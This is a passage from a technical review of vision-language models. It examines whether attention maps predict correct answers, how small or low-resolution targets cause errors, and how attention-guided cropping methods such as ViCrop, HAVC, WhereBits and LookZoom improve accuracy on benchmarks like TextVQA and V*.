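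The exact strength of the link is uncertain because some of the paper's figures don't fit together. The model answered 87 of the 200 puzzles correctly, or 43.5 percent. For the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option, the paper gives an accuracy of 35.7 percent. With a positive correlation, accuracy in that quarter should normally be higher than in the whole sample.

### Why the results differ

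Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Entropy and cluster counts, like the spatial entropy that Kang and colleagues used, describe the shape of an attention map but not whether it falls on the right object.

Neither paper's entropy formula corrects for attention sinks, which can also make a map look sharp. In the papers' main example, PaliGemma wrongly answers "No" when asked whether a dog is wearing a collar. Its attention map has an entropy of 0.321, about the same as if attention were spread evenly over 1.4 patches. The papers describe this as excellent attention to the dog, but the entropy would be the same if nearly all the attention were on a sink in the background.

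The ideal shape of an attention map also depends on the question. When LLaVA-1.5 is asked to count the baseball players in a picture of three, its attention forms three clusters, as it should, but the model answers "Four" with 92 percent probability. A single tight cluster would have been sharper but less suitable for counting. When researchers pool counting questions with questions about a single object, a link between sharpness and correctness in one group can cancel the opposite link in the other. Pooling different tasks doesn't fully explain why sharpness fails to predict correctness, because it also failed on POPE alone. But POPE has a similar problem, because some of its questions ask about absent objects.

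Yet even studies that use the location of the evidence don't always find a difference in attention between right and wrong answers. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, studied models that carry out intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. They divided the answer's attention to the annotated region by its average attention to background regions of the same size. In the middle layers of their own model, the evidence received about twice as much attention as the background. But the ratios for right and wrong answers were nearly the same across layers, and in some layers the ratio was higher for wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues had also found similar attention ratios for right and wrong answers.

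Those two studies averaged over every head in a layer, whereas Wang and colleagues used a few selected heads. Suppose a layer has 16 heads, and one of them is a localization head with an evidence share of 22.1 percent for right answers and 11.0 percent for wrong ones. If the other 15 always put 0.83 percent in the box, the layer's average is

$$\frac{22.1+15\times 0.83}{16}\approx 2.2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{11.0+15\times 0.83}{16}\approx 1.5\%$$

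The difference has shrunk from 11 points to 0.7. It would still be visible if the other 15 heads were perfectly steady, but their ordinary variation could easily hide it.

The table compares the measurements.

| Study | Heads | Measure | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann and colleagues | all, averaged | sharpness of the map | no difference |
| Xiao and colleagues | all in a layer, averaged | attention to the evidence relative to the background | nearly the same |
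| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | five localization heads | evidence share | 22.1% and 11.0% |
| *Mind's Eye* | all in the last layer, averaged | attention to the correct option | 24% and 17% |

*Mind's Eye* found a difference in attention between right and wrong answers despite averaging over heads, so the choice of heads can't fully explain whether a study finds one. Its models had to choose among several similar options, each a large region, which may make differences in attention easier to detect. Comparing selected heads with layer averages on the same right and wrong answers would show how much the choice of heads matters, but no study has done this yet.

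With averaged heads, *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* found a gap on POPE in attention between image tokens, 13.1 percent for right answers and 4.2 percent for wrong ones. The paper describes a prompt in which the image comes before the question. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so attention between image tokens must be the same whatever the question is. It can show how prominent the object was in the picture, but not whether the model looked for it. The lower figure for wrong answers may mean that the model tends to fail on small or inconspicuous objects.

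Questions about absent objects could also have produced the gap, because an absent object has no box. The paper doesn't explain how it handled these questions. If they counted as zero and made up 50 percent of the right answers and 84 percent of the wrong ones, the averages would be 13.1 and 4.2 percent even with identical figures for objects that were present.

The positive and near-zero results are also closer in size than they first appear. A correlation of 0.24 means that evidence share accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in correctness ($0.24^2\approx 0.06$). In the two reliability papers, attention features from only the heads that contributed most to the answer accounted for up to 8.0 percent in PaliGemma, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and less than 1 percent in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. The 8.0 percent is the best result from several features, so it may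 be partly luck, but it conflicts with the claim that attention maps contain no information about correctness.

### Weak attention can be a cause or a symptom

Even a strong correlation would not establish that weak attention causes wrong answers. It might, by leading to a selection failure.

But a loss of detail could produce the same pattern. Suppose a kite is so small in a photograph that the vision encoder hardly captures it. The vector for the token that covers the kite then holds little information about it, and the key that a head computes from this vector may match a question about the kite only weakly. In that case, the lost detail causes both the weak attention and the wrong answer. Correcting for the size of the box doesn't rule this out, because the encoder can capture two objects of the same size unequally well.

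Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes such differences. Wang and colleagues did this with 110 questions from V* and TreeBench, each with one right and one wrong response from Qwen3.5-4B. They compared attention to the evidence with attention to a background area of the same size, on a scale where 0.5 means equal attention to both and 1 means attention only to the evidence.

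The score fell from 0.71 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.61 in the last tenth and 0.59 at the answer, in both right and wrong responses. So attention to the evidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on these questions. This suggests that some of the correlation in the other tests comes from differences between questions, with models attending less to the evidence on harder questions and also getting more of them wrong.

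The comparison isn't conclusive. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so it excludes those the model always gets wrong, where attention might be weakest. It also averages attention over positions sampled throughout the reasoning, which could hide a lapse at the one moment when the model reads the crucial detail.

To test whether weak attention to the evidence causes a model's errors, researchers have to change how strongly the model attends to it without changing the picture or the question, and see whether wrong answers become right. Masking experiments don't settle this because they don't explain the errors of an intact model.

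## When the detail is too small to read

Even when a head attends to the right image tokens, those tokens may lack the detail needed to answer the question. This resolution failure can occur because shrinking the picture removes the detail before it reaches the vision encoder, or because its pixels reach the encoder but cover too few patches for the language model to make it out. A close-up could help in both cases.

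### Accuracy by target size

Zhang and colleagues sorted their 4,370 TextVQA questions by how much of the picture the box around the answer covers. The box covers less than 0.5 percent in 773 questions (small), 0.5 to 5 percent in 2,411 (medium), and at least 5 percent in 1,186 (large). In LLaVA-1.5, 0.5 percent of the picture corresponds to about three of the 576 image tokens.

The researchers then asked the same questions with a second image added. To make it, they cropped the original photo to the smallest square containing the true box and enlarged the crop to the model's input size. The table shows accuracy without and with this crop.

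| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

Without the crop, every model did worst on small targets. With it, every model gained most on small targets and least on large ones.

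In the first three models, the crop reversed the order, and small targets became the easiest. Questions about large targets therefore seem harder for some reason other than size, perhaps because large boxes often contain more text. If so, LLaVA-1.5's 11-point gap between large and small targets without the crop understates how much size matters.

### What else a crop changes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the small size of the targets causes the errors. The experiment does show that a close-up helps, but a close-up changes several things at once:

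- **Pixels:** the average TextVQA photo is 954 pixels wide, and LLaVA-1.5 shrinks it to 336. The crop comes from the original, so it can restore lost detail.
- **Tokens:** a target that covered three image tokens can now cover hundreds.
- **Surroundings:** the second image leaves out most of the objects and text that compete with the target.
- **Location:** the crop shows the model which part of the picture matters.

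The gain could therefore come from fixing a failure of location, resolution or selection.

Even with the crop, LLaVA-1.5 falls 30 points short of a perfect score on small targets. Part of that gap is partial credit, which TextVQA gives when only one or two of its ten annotators gave the model's answer. Some of the remaining errors could be resolution failures. In an average photo, a square box at the 0.5 percent cutoff is only about 62 pixels wide, and enlarging it can't restore letters that the camera didn't capture. In other cases, the model may have read the text correctly but answered with the wrong part of it.

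### Separating pixels, tokens and surroundings

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these effects separately in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* They first shrank each picture to about one-seventeenth of its pixels, or a quarter of its width. They selected the questions that a model answered wrongly from the shrunken picture but correctly when they added a crop of the true region from the original. They excluded cases where a crop of a random region also worked.

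For each of these errors, they looked for the smallest change that would fix it, trying four kinds that ranged from reusing the region's existing image tokens to supplying the original pixels. A fix counted only if the same change applied to a random region failed. The table shows the percentage of errors for which each kind was the smallest change that worked. ZoomBench is another benchmark about small details. The TextVQA figures cover only the two Qwen models.

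| Cheapest change that fixed the error | V* | ZoomBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the region's existing tokens | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Hide the surroundings, or encode the region again at the same size | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| Enlarge the pixels the model had already received | 42 | 32 | 36 |
| Supply the original pixels | 23 | 41 | 50 |

For about a third or more of the errors on each benchmark, the simplest fix was to enlarge the pixels the model had already received. Enlarging them adds no information, so the shrunken picture already contained the necessary detail, but the model needed more tokens to read it.

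The clearest evidence comes from comparing two crops of the same pixels the model received, one at its original size and one enlarged. Both show the model where to look and remove the surroundings, so they differ only in how finely the model encodes the target. On V* and ZoomBench, the original-size crop fixed 20 to 27 percent of the errors, depending on the model, and the enlarged crop fixed 65 to 74 percent. Enlarging a random region fixed at most 2 percent. These figures also include pictures that the researchers had shrunk less severely.

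Enlarging the target also gives a head more target tokens to draw on, so part of this gain could come from better selection. But when the model received only the target's original tokens, it corrected just 13 to 27 percent of the errors. Competition from other tokens therefore can't explain most of the gain, although a handful of tokens is an unusual input for the model.

The share of errors that required the original pixels depended strongly on how far the researchers had shrunk the picture. When they kept a quarter of the pixels instead of a seventeenth, the share fell to 12 percent on V* and 23 percent on the other two benchmarks. The higher figures in the table are upper limits, because some regions needed more enlargement than the standard crop gave them. When the researchers tried a range of sizes, 68 to 94 percent of the errors in the most heavily shrunken pictures did not require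 the original pixels. Objects typically had to be enlarged to 6 to 12 times their width in the shrunken picture, while enlarging text beyond 4 times helped little.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HiDe*, blame interference from the background rather than small object size, because hiding the background helped. Enlarging entire V* pictures without cropping them brought no stable improvement in Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3, and it could even lower accuracy on questions about several objects.

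The two studies mostly tested different conditions. *HiDe* started from the original high-resolution pictures, where the target had more tokens. When Ge and colleagues used pictures near their original resolution, they too could fix most of the errors by hiding the surroundings or encoding the region again at the same size. Enlarging the whole picture also enlarges everything that competes with the target, so the lack of a gain from doing so doesn't rule out a resolution problem.

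### How sensitive newer models are

Unlike LLaVA-1.5, newer models can accept most photos at full size, which removes most of the benefit of cropping for text in ordinary photos. At full resolution, adding a crop of the true region raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 76.4 to 78.6 percent, while Qwen3-VL-8B's barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.2 percent. LLaVA-1.5 had gained about 17 points on average across the three size groups.

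Ge and colleagues don't break down the full-resolution results by target size, so the effect on small text could be larger than the average. But if small targets make up 18 percent of the questions, as they did in the original study, and account for the whole 2.2-point gain, accuracy on them rose by about 12 points, compared with 31 in LLaVA-1.5.

The crop still helps on V*, where the targets are small objects in large pictures. It raised accuracy from 79.1 to 93.7 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 84.3 to 95.3 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B, even though both models had already received every pixel.

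Current commercial models still lose detail in very large pictures. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested whether seven models could read random five-character codes, each on a plain gray background with a thick red ring around it. The ring and the plain background make the code easy to find, and a model can't guess a random code from experience. Errors on very small codes are therefore hard to explain except as resolution failures.

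Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read letters 4.2 pixels high half the time on a canvas 1,024 pixels wide. On a canvas 8,000 pixels wide, it needed letters 12.0 pixels high to do as well. Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 4.2 and 13.2 pixels. Anthropic's service shrinks the larger canvas before Claude receives it. When the researchers reduced its width by a further factor of 1.74, the height Sonnet needed rose almost exactly in proportion, by a factor of 1.78.

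Another way to measure the limit is the number of tokens that a target spans on each side:

$$\text{span}=\frac{\text{width of the target in the received picture}}{\text{width of one token}}$$

*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an architectural drawing 11,236 pixels wide. Fitting the drawing into 2,500 tokens shrinks a 74-pixel symbol to about 13 pixels. If each token covers an area 32 pixels across, the symbol spans 0.4 tokens. Doubling the token limit would increase that span by only 41 percent, because the extra tokens have to cover both width and height.

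To test the effect of tokens without cropping the picture, Shi and colleagues changed only Gemini 3.8's token limit. At the three settings, from lowest to highest, the model found 44, 54 and 71 percent of targets 8 pixels wide. Nothing pointed to the targets or removed their surroundings, so the improvement must come from the tokens.

The span a model needs has fallen quickly. To find 90 percent of the targets with 90 percent precision, Gemini 3.8 needs a span of 0.76 tokens and Gemini 4 needs 0.29, although both use about 1,090 tokens per picture. On full architectural drawings, Gemini 4 found 85 percent of the symbols, and 98 percent when the researchers sent each drawing in overlapping sections. GPT-6.1 found 97 percent without splitting and 100 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

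Splitting a picture also reduces how much the model has to search at once. When Shi and colleagues packed eight sections of a drawing into one picture, the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found fell from 77 to 47 percent. Each symbol still had the same number of tokens, so the fall came from the amount of content, not lower resolution.

Vohra and Xu's results on real photos suggest that both effects matter. They sent Claude an overview and up to nine tiles that together covered the whole photo, so the tiles gave no hint about where to look. The tiles raised Sonnet's accuracy by 17.2 points on photos that Anthropic's service would otherwise have shrunk, and by 5.3 points on photos that Claude already received at full size. The difference is a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost to shrinking, because the two groups contain different questions.

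A model may give no sign that it lacks the detail it needs, so a confident wrong answer is poor evidence that it could read that detail. When the tiles led to the right answer but the whole photo didn't, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer from the whole photo 43 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 9 percent for the two Claude models.

### Hiding the evidence instead of enlarging it

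Wang and colleagues hid the evidence region from Qwen3.5-4B and compared the effect with that of hiding an equally large region elsewhere. They divided 524 questions from V* and TreeBench into three groups by the size of the evidence.

| Evidence as a share of the picture | Accuracy with another region hidden | Loss from hiding the evidence instead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.21% | 70.1 | 27.6 points |
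| 0.21–2.4% | 62.3 | 25.1 points |
| Above 2.4% | 45.1 | 13.7 points |

Hiding the evidence causes the largest loss when the evidence is smallest. This suggests that the model often reads very small details and depends on them, because hiding a detail it couldn't read would make little difference.

The trend with size may also come from the mix of questions in each size group. Hiding the evidence lowered accuracy by 38.7 points on V* and 12.6 on TreeBench. V* questions are about small objects, so they probably make up more of the smallest group. They are also easier for this model, so it has more correct answers to lose.

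Another of their experiments suggests that cropping helps both by selecting the relevant region and by showing it at higher resolution. On computer-generated scenes with small objects, keeping only the evidence tokens raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy by 16.8 points, while a newly encoded crop raised it by 27.7. Keeping only those tokens adds no detail, so only the additional gain of about 11 points could come from better resolution.

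### When the model has not found the region

Cropping to the true region can't show whether the model had located the evidence itself, because the researchers choose the region. Ge and colleagues therefore asked their three models to write a box around the necessary region in the heavily shrunken V* and ZoomBench pictures. The box covered the target's center for only 19 to 62 percent of the questions. When the researchers used these boxes instead of the true ones, the models still made 33 to 78 percent of the errors that the true crop had fixed, whichever change the researchers tried.

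The box coordinates a model writes can understate how well it locates something. LLaVA-1.5's attention, for example, was far more accurate than its written coordinates. Still, many errors that cropping to the target's true location fixes may involve location as well as resolution, because low resolution can also make a target hard to find.

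## Cropping the image where the model attends

Someone has to mark the true region before the image can be cropped to it. ViCrop, a method from Zhang and colleagues, instead uses the model's own attention or gradients to choose the crop. It requires access to the model's internals but no training.

### How ViCrop chooses a crop

ViCrop starts with an importance map, which scores each patch of the image. Zhang and colleagues tried maps based on relative attention, gradient-weighted attention and input gradients.

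The relative-attention map divides the model's attention to the image when given the question by its attention when given a generic prompt. It uses attention from a single layer, layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5, averaged over that layer's heads.

The gradient-weighted map doesn't need the generic prompt. Let $A$ be the attention weights from the token that starts the answer, and let $v$ be the log probability of the model's most likely first answer token. The map is

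$$\tilde A=A\odot\max\left(0,\frac{\partial v}{\partial A}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The gradient measures how much $v$ would rise if an attention weight rose slightly. A background sink with a weight of 0.10 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.01, while a word with a weight of 0.02 and a gradient of 3 scores 0.06. Negative gradients count as zero, because more attention to those patches would make the model less certain. One drawback is that the map favors patches that support the answer the model is about to give, even if that answer is wrong.

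The input-gradient map measures how strongly each pixel affects $v$, without using attention. These gradients can be large in flat areas such as blue sky, so the method keeps only pixels near edges and then averages over each patch.

ViCrop turns any of these maps into a crop in four steps:

1. Take windows of six sizes, from 1 to 2 times the model's input size. For LLaVA-1.5 they are 336 to 672 pixels wide in the original picture.
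2. Slide each window over the map and keep the position with the highest sum.
3. For each size, subtract the average sum at the neighboring positions. Choose the size with the largest difference.
4. Cut that window from the original picture, resize it to the model's input size, and add its tokens to those of the full picture.

The third step is a rule of thumb for avoiding windows that are too large or too small. Suppose the best small window contains 0.30 of the map's total and its neighbors average 0.22, a difference of 0.08. The best large window contains 0.60 and its neighbors average 0.57, a difference of only 0.03, because a slightly shifted window still covers the target. ViCrop chooses the small window because its difference is larger. A window much smaller than the target would also have a small difference, since it would stay inside the target when shifted.

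LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the full photo, but a 336-pixel window cropped from it keeps its original size. For an average TextVQA photo, text is therefore about 2.8 times as wide in the window as in the shrunken photo, and it covers about eight times as many tokens.

### Accuracy and cost

The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with two of the maps. DocVQA asks about scanned documents, and GQA mostly about large objects.

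| Importance map | TextVQA | V* | DocVQA | POPE | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.8 | 42.4 | 16.0 | 85.3 | 60.5 |
| Relative attention | 55.2 | 62.3 | 19.6 | 87.3 | 61.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.1 | 57.1 | 19.8 | 87.0 | 61.0 |

Cropping the image to the region the model attends to raises accuracy most on TextVQA and V*, where small details matter, and hardly changes it on GQA. Cropping based on input gradients helps less, with accuracy of 51.7 percent on TextVQA and 46.1 percent on V*.

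On TextVQA, the relative-attention crop added 7.4 points. A crop of the true region added roughly 17 on a slightly smaller set of questions, so the automatic crops must often miss the answer or include too much around it. They still did better than crops chosen with separate vision models. The best of those used Segment Anything to propose regions and CLIP to match them with the question, and it reached 49.4 percent.

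On one GPU, the relative-attention version adds 1.16 seconds per question, about as long as LLaVA-1.5 takes to generate seven tokens. This delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer. The crop also doubles the number of image tokens.

Zhang and colleagues found that ViCrop has particular trouble with counting and with relations between objects, because it can focus on only one region. For example, if the question is whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle and the two are at opposite ends of the picture, a close-up can show only one of them.

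### Locating the target can depend on resolution

Pictures in the V* benchmark average 2,246 pixels wide, so LLaVA-1.5 shrinks them almost sevenfold. ViCrop therefore divides each picture here into blocks less than 1,024 pixels on a side and computes an importance map for each block separately. It joins the maps, then chooses a window as usual. An average V* picture would make six blocks, and LLaVA-1.5 would shrink each one only a little more than twofold.

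When Zhang and colleagues left out this step, accuracy with the relative-attention crop fell from 62.3 to 47.6 percent. The final crop comes from the original picture either way, so the 14.7-point drop must come mainly from where the crop falls. At LLaVA-1.5's normal resolution, its attention apparently often misses these targets. Zhang and colleagues concluded from TextVQA that models attend to the right place, but that conclusion doesn't extend to V*.

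Each block also contains fewer objects that compete for attention, so resolution may not be the only reason the blocks help. They don't help every model, however. In InstructBLIP, they raised accuracy by 3.7 points with the relative-attention map but lowered it by about 5 points with each of the gradient maps.

Hu, Xu and Hu (2026), in *Zoom Where the Answer Looks*, isolated the effect of resolution more cleanly by changing only the number of image tokens. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B 300 questions about documents, supplied the correct answers, and recorded where the answer tokens attended. They then drew a box around the connected area of high attention at the attention map's peak. The box covered 54 percent of the evidence region with 98 image tokens, 70 percent with 392, and 83 percent with 1,568.

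The evidence share hardly changed, at 28 percent with the fewest tokens and 27 percent with the most. Attention was therefore close to the evidence even at low resolution. But its peak was less precise, which the evidence share alone does not show, and a crop around the peak could cut off nearly half of what the model needed to read.

### Choosing the heads

ViCrop averages attention over all the heads in a layer, most of which don't track the object. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (Xie, Pan and Zhang, 2026) introduces HAVC, which instead uses heads selected by a text-reading test. The model reads 1,000 images of text, and each time it writes a correct token, a head earns a score if the token it attends to most lies on the corresponding text. Smaller text regions earn higher scores. HAVC keeps the heads whose average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is above 0.5.

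For each question, HAVC then uses its own version of spatial entropy to discard heads with scattered attention maps. It ranks the remaining heads by how compact their maps are and by how much the probability of the model's answer would rise if their attention increased. It combines the maps of the top eight heads into the importance map.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA with crops chosen in different ways.

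| Crop chosen by | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No crop | 46.4 |
| Random choice | 46.0 |
| All heads | 47.9 |
| Heads that pass the reading test | 56.5 |
| Full HAVC method | 57.6 |

The reading test accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and filtering by spatial entropy alone adds only 0.4 points to it. The control, a random crop, didn't help, so the other gains can't come merely from showing the model a second picture.

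But ViCrop, which doesn't select heads, reached about 55 to 56 percent with the same model by correcting the attention with a generic prompt or gradients. Both approaches remove attention that has little to do with the question, so it makes sense that their results are close.

On V*, Xie and colleagues report 49.7 percent for HAVC and 47.6 percent for ViCrop with relative attention. Zhang and colleagues got the same ViCrop score without processing the image in blocks, so the comparison probably omits that step. With it, ViCrop reached 62.3 percent, well above HAVC.

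### Choosing layers without labels

The choice of layer made little difference for LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, where averaging relative attention over all layers gave 55.5 percent. It can matter more in other models, and there may be no labeled questions for finding a new model's best layer. *Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes WhereBits, which chooses layers using questions without answers or boxes.

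Uncorrected attention can be a poor guide to where to crop. On questions about objects in COCO photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B's mean attention peaked at the top-left image token 89 percent of the time. The peak was on the right object for 9.7 percent of the questions, while a randomly chosen token would have been on it for 19.3 percent. On V*, only 2 to 7 percent of the crops based on this model's mean attention contained the target, and they didn't improve its accuracy. Across five models, an average of 17 percent of such crops contained the target.

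WhereBits compares each head's attention under the question, $t$, with its attention under a generic prompt, $g$. A question can change whether the head looks at the image, meaning how much of its attention goes there, and where within the image it looks. Let $m$ be the total attention on the image and $P$ the way that attention is distributed over the image tokens. If all the text tokens count as a single outcome, the overall change splits exactly into two parts:

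$$D=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bin}}(m^t\,\|\,m^g)}_{\text{whether}}+\underbrace{m^t\,\mathrm{KL}(P^t\,\|\,P^g)}_{\text{where}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, here in bits. The version marked "bin" compares only the split between image and text.

Suppose the question raises one head's attention to the image from 0.2 to 0.4 but doesn't change how the head distributes that attention within the image. The "whether" part is 0.15 bits and the "where" part is 0. Another head always puts 0.3 of its attention on the image. Under the generic prompt it divides this equally between the left and right halves, and under the question it puts 90 percent of it on the left half. Its "whether" part is 0 and its "where" part is 0.16 bits. The two heads change by almost the same amount, but only the change in the second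 head can help locate the object.

Even with a plain gray image, the two prompts can produce different distributions, for example because one is longer. WhereBits therefore subtracts the "where" bits measured on a gray image, averages the remainder over many questions, and gives the most weight to the layers with the highest averages.

Across six models, the peak of the WhereBits map fell on the right object for 72.3 percent of the COCO questions, compared with 22.1 percent for mean attention and 73.1 percent for ViCrop with a layer chosen from annotated boxes. Crops from WhereBits and ViCrop were also about equally useful. Five models averaged 44.2 percent on V* without a crop, 50.2 percent with WhereBits and 50.4 percent with the tuned ViCrop layer. WhereBits therefore mainly saves the work of labeling, since ten unlabeled questions are enough to set its layer weights.

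Separating "where" from "whether" matters less in practice than in theory. Using the total change, without separating the two parts, lowered pointing accuracy on COCO by 0.9 points, while using only the "whether" part lowered it by 10.8.

Fu and colleagues also found that on V*, Qwen3-VL often stopped answering with an option letter after they added a crop, so they compared the probabilities of the letters. When they scored written answers instead, the average gain from WhereBits fell from 6.0 points to 2.6, with a confidence interval that included zero. A crop may thus look useless partly because the model no longer follows the answer format.

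Crops from a poor attention map can also raise accuracy. On TextVQA, crops from mean attention raised accuracy in four models from 56.4 to 63.2 percent, slightly more than WhereBits crops did (62.3 percent). Better scores after cropping are therefore only rough evidence of how precisely a map locates the target.

### Deciding when to crop

ViCrop adds a crop to every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without one. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the crop causes an error. A model is asked what is prohibited when driving on a street and correctly answers "speeding". After it receives a crop of a sign that reads "SLOW DOWN", it answers "slow down". The crop shows relevant text in full detail, but that text makes a wrong answer more likely.

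LookWise first has the model answer from the full image and averages the probabilities of the answer tokens. It adds a crop only if this average is below a threshold. To choose the crop, LookWise has the model name the objects in the question, then records the model's attention under a prompt such as "where is the red sign". If the question is about two objects, the crop can cover both, which addresses ViCrop's weakness on questions about relations between objects.

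Most of the accuracy gain comes from searching for the target by name. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ViCrop left accuracy on V* unchanged at 75.9 percent. Searching by the target's name and cropping every picture raised it to 85.9 percent. Skipping the crop when the model was confident in its answer raised it to 86.4 percent, which is one more correct answer out of 191.

The confidence test can save time. On AOKVQA, a benchmark of questions that require everyday knowledge, LookWise cropped only 32 percent of the pictures and took less than half as long as when it cropped all of them. Accuracy rose from 72.0 to 73.1 percent, but this result used the best of three thresholds derived from AOKVQA itself. With a fixed threshold of 0.92, accuracy was 72.05 percent, almost the same as when LookWise cropped every picture. On V*, where most questions still needed a crop, the test made the method slower because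 the model had to answer many questions twice.

Shen and colleagues support the test by showing that when the model's confidence is low, it tends to rise after a crop. But a more confident answer isn't necessarily correct. The test also skips the crop when the model is confidently wrong, as the Gemini models that Vohra and Xu tested on detailed photos often were.

### Enlarging the attended words

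Instead of cropping a rendered page of text, a program can redraw it with the important words in larger letters, which keeps the rest of the text readable. Zeng and colleagues call their version attention-guided adaptive rendering (AGAR).

The first experiment enlarged the true evidence by 50 percent in 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Before the enlargement, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 68.5 percent of them wrongly. Enlarging the evidence corrected about a third of these errors but made about a sixth of the correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 16 percentage points.

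AGAR has to find the words to enlarge on its own. It averages attention over the second half of the layers, takes the eight most-attended image tokens on a page, and enlarges every word that overlaps them. The model then answers from the modified page.

| Words enlarged, Qwen3-VL-8B on HotpotQA | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 39.7 |
| Around eight random tokens | 41.8 |
| The whole page, slightly | 41.4 |
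| Around the eight most-attended tokens | 46.9 |

All three ways of enlarging text used a similar number of image tokens, 291 to 301 per page on average, so most of AGAR's advantage must come from which words it enlarges. This is good evidence that the model's attention contains useful information about where the answer is.

Part of the gain seems to come from improved legibility. When Zeng and colleagues blurred the pages, AGAR gained up to 17.6 points, compared with 6.8 on clean pages in the same series of tests. Competing text also lowered the F1 score, from 67.0 when a page contained only the two relevant paragraphs to 39.4 when it also contained eight others. AGAR recovered 10.6 points of this loss, and its relative gain was smallest on pages without the extra paragraphs.

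The method needs the original text and its position on the page, so it can't be used on an ordinary photograph.

### Cropping in newer models

Hu and colleagues tested ViCrop on Qwen3-VL with different limits on the number of tokens per image, averaging accuracy over five benchmarks about documents, charts and other pictures with text. With a limit of 98 tokens, ViCrop raised the 8B model's accuracy from 47.9 to 53.5 percent. With a limit of 392, it lowered accuracy from 81.8 to 81.3 percent in the 8B model and from 74.2 to 72.6 percent in the 2B model.

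The benefit of a crop depends on how much detail the picture lost before it reached the model. Hu and colleagues divided the number of pixels in each original picture by the number the model received. When this ratio was below 1.6, an attention-guided crop lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points. When it was above 18, the crop raised accuracy by 10.3 to 15.1 points.

They also found a better way to choose the region, which they call LookZoom. It adds a special "look" token to the prompt and trains only that token, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. During training, the model answers each question from a version of the picture with 1,568 tokens, and LookZoom records where the model attends as it answers. Through a form of distillation, the look token learns to attend to the same places in a much smaller version of the picture, before the model has written any of its answer. The model still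 needs a crop to answer a new question, but the look token now determines where to make it.

The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B. All methods except "no crop" use two images, each with the number of tokens shown.

| Method | 98 tokens | 196 tokens | 392 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 44.7 | 65.0 | 78.8 |
| ViCrop | 50.8 | 68.2 | 79.2 |
| Look token, rest of model unchanged | 66.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
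| Look token, model also trained to use crops | 72.0 | 81.6 | 85.1 |

At equal token counts in the table, ViCrop scored 50.8 percent with two images of 98 tokens each, while a single picture of 196 tokens scored 65.0 percent. ViCrop's extra tokens would have been better used on the full picture. Cropping with the look token scored 66.4 percent, above the single picture, even before the model was trained to use crops.

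Learning from high-resolution attention improved accuracy. In a shorter training run, a look token that learned from answers on the small picture reached 60.5 percent with 98 tokens, compared with 67.0 percent for one that learned from the 1,568-token version. The cropping rule also mattered. With ordinary attention from the best layers, replacing another cropping rule with LookZoom's raised accuracy from 54.1 to 61.6 percent. Some failures of attention-guided cropping may therefore come from how a method turns the attention map into a box.

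Wang and colleagues tested ViCrop on the reasoning model Qwen3.5-4B. Accuracy over three high-resolution benchmarks rose from 74.1 to 75.9 percent, while crops from a fixed grid left it at 74.1. Accuracy rose 1.4 points on HR-Bench 4K and 3.1 on TreeBench, but stayed at 84.8 percent on V*. ViCrop needed two extra passes through the model for every question.

The lack of a gain on V* contrasts with the 20 points ViCrop added in LLaVA-1.5. Close-ups can probably still help on this benchmark, since a crop of the true region raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy there by 11 points. Qwen3.5-4B may already read most of the targets that its attention can find, in which case fixing the remaining errors would require a better crop.

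### Models that ignore the crops they request

Some newer models learn to request crops themselves. They write the coordinates of a box, receive a close-up of that region as a second image, and continue reasoning. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two such models use the crops they receive. DeepEyes learned to crop through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good results, and CoF-sft learned from worked examples.

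Each model requested a crop as usual, but received either random noise or the true region instead. The table shows accuracy on V* under two limits on the number of tokens for the full image.

| Model and token limit | Requested crop | Noise | True region |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, 16,384 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| DeepEyes, 1,024 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| CoF-sft, 16,384 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| CoF-sft, 1,024 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 83.8 |

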